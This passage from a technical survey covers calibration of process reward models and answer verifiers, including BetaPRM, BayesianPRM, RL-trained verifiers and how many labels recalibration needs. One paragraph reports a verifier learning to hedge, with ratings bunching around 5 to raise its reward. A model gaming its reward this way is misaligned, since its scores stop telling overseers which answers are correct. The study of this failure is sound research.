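Li and colleagues picked among 16 answers by averaging the means over each answer's steps and subtracting a penalty for steps with a high σ. Averaged across four benchmarks of maths problems with images, this beat an ordinary PRM by 1.3 to 3.4 points, depending on the PRM's base model. The gain can't be credited to the reliability estimates alone, because the training and the selection rule had both changed. They also used the estimates to decide when to stop sampling. They stopped once the best answer's pessimistic score exceeded every other answer's optimistic score, and until then they rewrote answers from a doubtful step.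 This cut the number of generated tokens by 17–34% and slightly raised accuracy.

However, reporting uncertainty doesn't make the mean calibrated. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, retrained BetaPRM from its published code and measured an average ECE of 0.29 on four image benchmarks, compared with 0.26 for an ordinary PRM. BetaPRM was still slightly better at choosing among 16 answers, with 55.7% accuracy against 55.0%.

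Qiao and colleagues trace a PRM's error to two sources. Let r be its score for a partial solution, q₁ the success rate of the generator that produced the training labels, and q₂ that of the generator in use. Then

r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

They call the first bracket PRM uncertainty and the second policy uncertainty. If the PRM gives 0.8 where the labelling generator succeeds 70% of the time and the generator in use succeeds 40% of the time, 0.1 of the 0.4 error comes from imperfect training and 0.3 from the change of generator. More training data of the same kind would reduce only the 0.1.

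BayesianPRM trains 20 output heads on one shared model. A small network, trained on separate problems, gives more weight to the heads that best fit the observed counts for similar partial solutions. BayesianPRM then favours low scores by multiplying each head's weight by exp(−r/0.05), where r is that head's score. If two heads with equal weights before this step give 0.6 and 0.5, the combined score is 0.51 instead of 0.55. On the four image benchmarks, average ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.19, and accuracy with 16 answers rose from 55.0% to 56.5%. With another generator, Qwen3-VL-8B, average ECE fell from 0.23 to 0.16.

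BayesianPRM has the advantage of needing no labels from the generator in use. Without those labels, though, its adjustment toward low scores relies on an untested assumption that the new generator is weaker than the old one. If the new generator were stronger, the adjustment would increase the error. The adjustment also has no effect where all 20 heads agree, even if their scores are all too high.

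### Training a verifier to rate honestly

In *Calibrated Reasoning*, Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B as a verifier. The verifier reads a question and two proposed answers, writes out its reasoning, and rates each answer from 0 to 10. The training data contained 3,634 pairs of answers to 628 maths questions. The reward function converts a rating v to a probability, p̂ = 0.1 + 0.08v, and gives log p̂ for a correct answer and log(1 − p̂) for a wrong one.

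If an answer is correct with probability c given the verifier's evidence, the expected reward is c log p̂ + (1 − c) log(1 − p̂), which is highest when p̂ = c. The ideal rating is therefore (c − 0.1)/0.08. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct should get 7.5, and anything at or above 90% should get 10. Even after perfect training, dividing the ratings by ten would give slightly overconfident probabilities above 0.5, so a user who needs probabilities should calculate them as 0.1 + 0.08 × rating.

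Before training, the model rated nearly every answer 10, and about half the answers were correct whatever the rating. After training, the ratings spread over the scale, and accuracy rose with the rating, staying close to the line for perfect calibration. The gap between the ratings of correct and wrong answers to AIME 2024 problems also widened. Garg and colleagues plot the calibration but don't report an ECE. They held out 294 pairs for validation and don't say whether they kept pairs from the same question in the same split.

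The reward also allows a version of the low-constant problem. When half the answers are correct, rating everything 10 earns −1.20 per answer on average, while rating everything 5 earns −0.69, so a verifier can raise its reward a lot just by learning to hedge. Something like this happened in a second stage of training, when the team added programming problems and the ratings bunched around 5. The team responded by allowing longer reasoning, removing the hardest problems and adding a term that rewards more varied output.

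### How many labels, and when not to bother

The number of labels needed depends on how flexible the adjustment is. If the share of correct answers in a histogram bin is about 0.8, estimating it to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes roughly 250 independent answers. Ten such bins take about 2,500. Temperature scaling needs fewer because it pools all the answers to estimate a single number, T. In the 100-answer example, the 95% interval for T runs from about 1.4 to 3.7, which puts the adjusted value of a raw 0.92 between 0.66 and 0.86. Using only the 20 answers with that score would give a range from 0.56 to 0.94. The narrower range is trustworthy only if dividing the log-odds by a constant is the right correction.

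Whether to label more problems or more answers per problem depends on whether an expert or software does the labelling. An expert's time is better spent on one answer to each of many problems. If software compares answers with a reference, extra answers to the same problem require only more computation, though the total can be large. With 20 steps per solution, the design of Park and colleagues involves 500 × 8 × 20 = 80,000 partial solutions and 640,000 continuations for each generator. A system that only needs an estimate before the generator starts writing could use the 4,000 full solutions and skip the continuations, which is one reason to decide how the scores will be used before collecting labels.

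Recalibration does not always help. A strictly increasing map does not change the results of best-of-n with one verifier or of a tuned acceptance threshold, since both depend only on the order of the scores. Labels may also be more useful for tuning the decision directly, as with the single fitted number in weighted voting. If the scores barely separate correct answers from wrong ones, a good fit will move them all close to the base rate, which makes them calibrated but does not help tell the answers apart.

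Even when recalibration is worthwhile, the system should use the original scores to choose among answers. With the adapters that Park and colleagues trained, a single run of the PRM produces both the original and the recalibrated scores.
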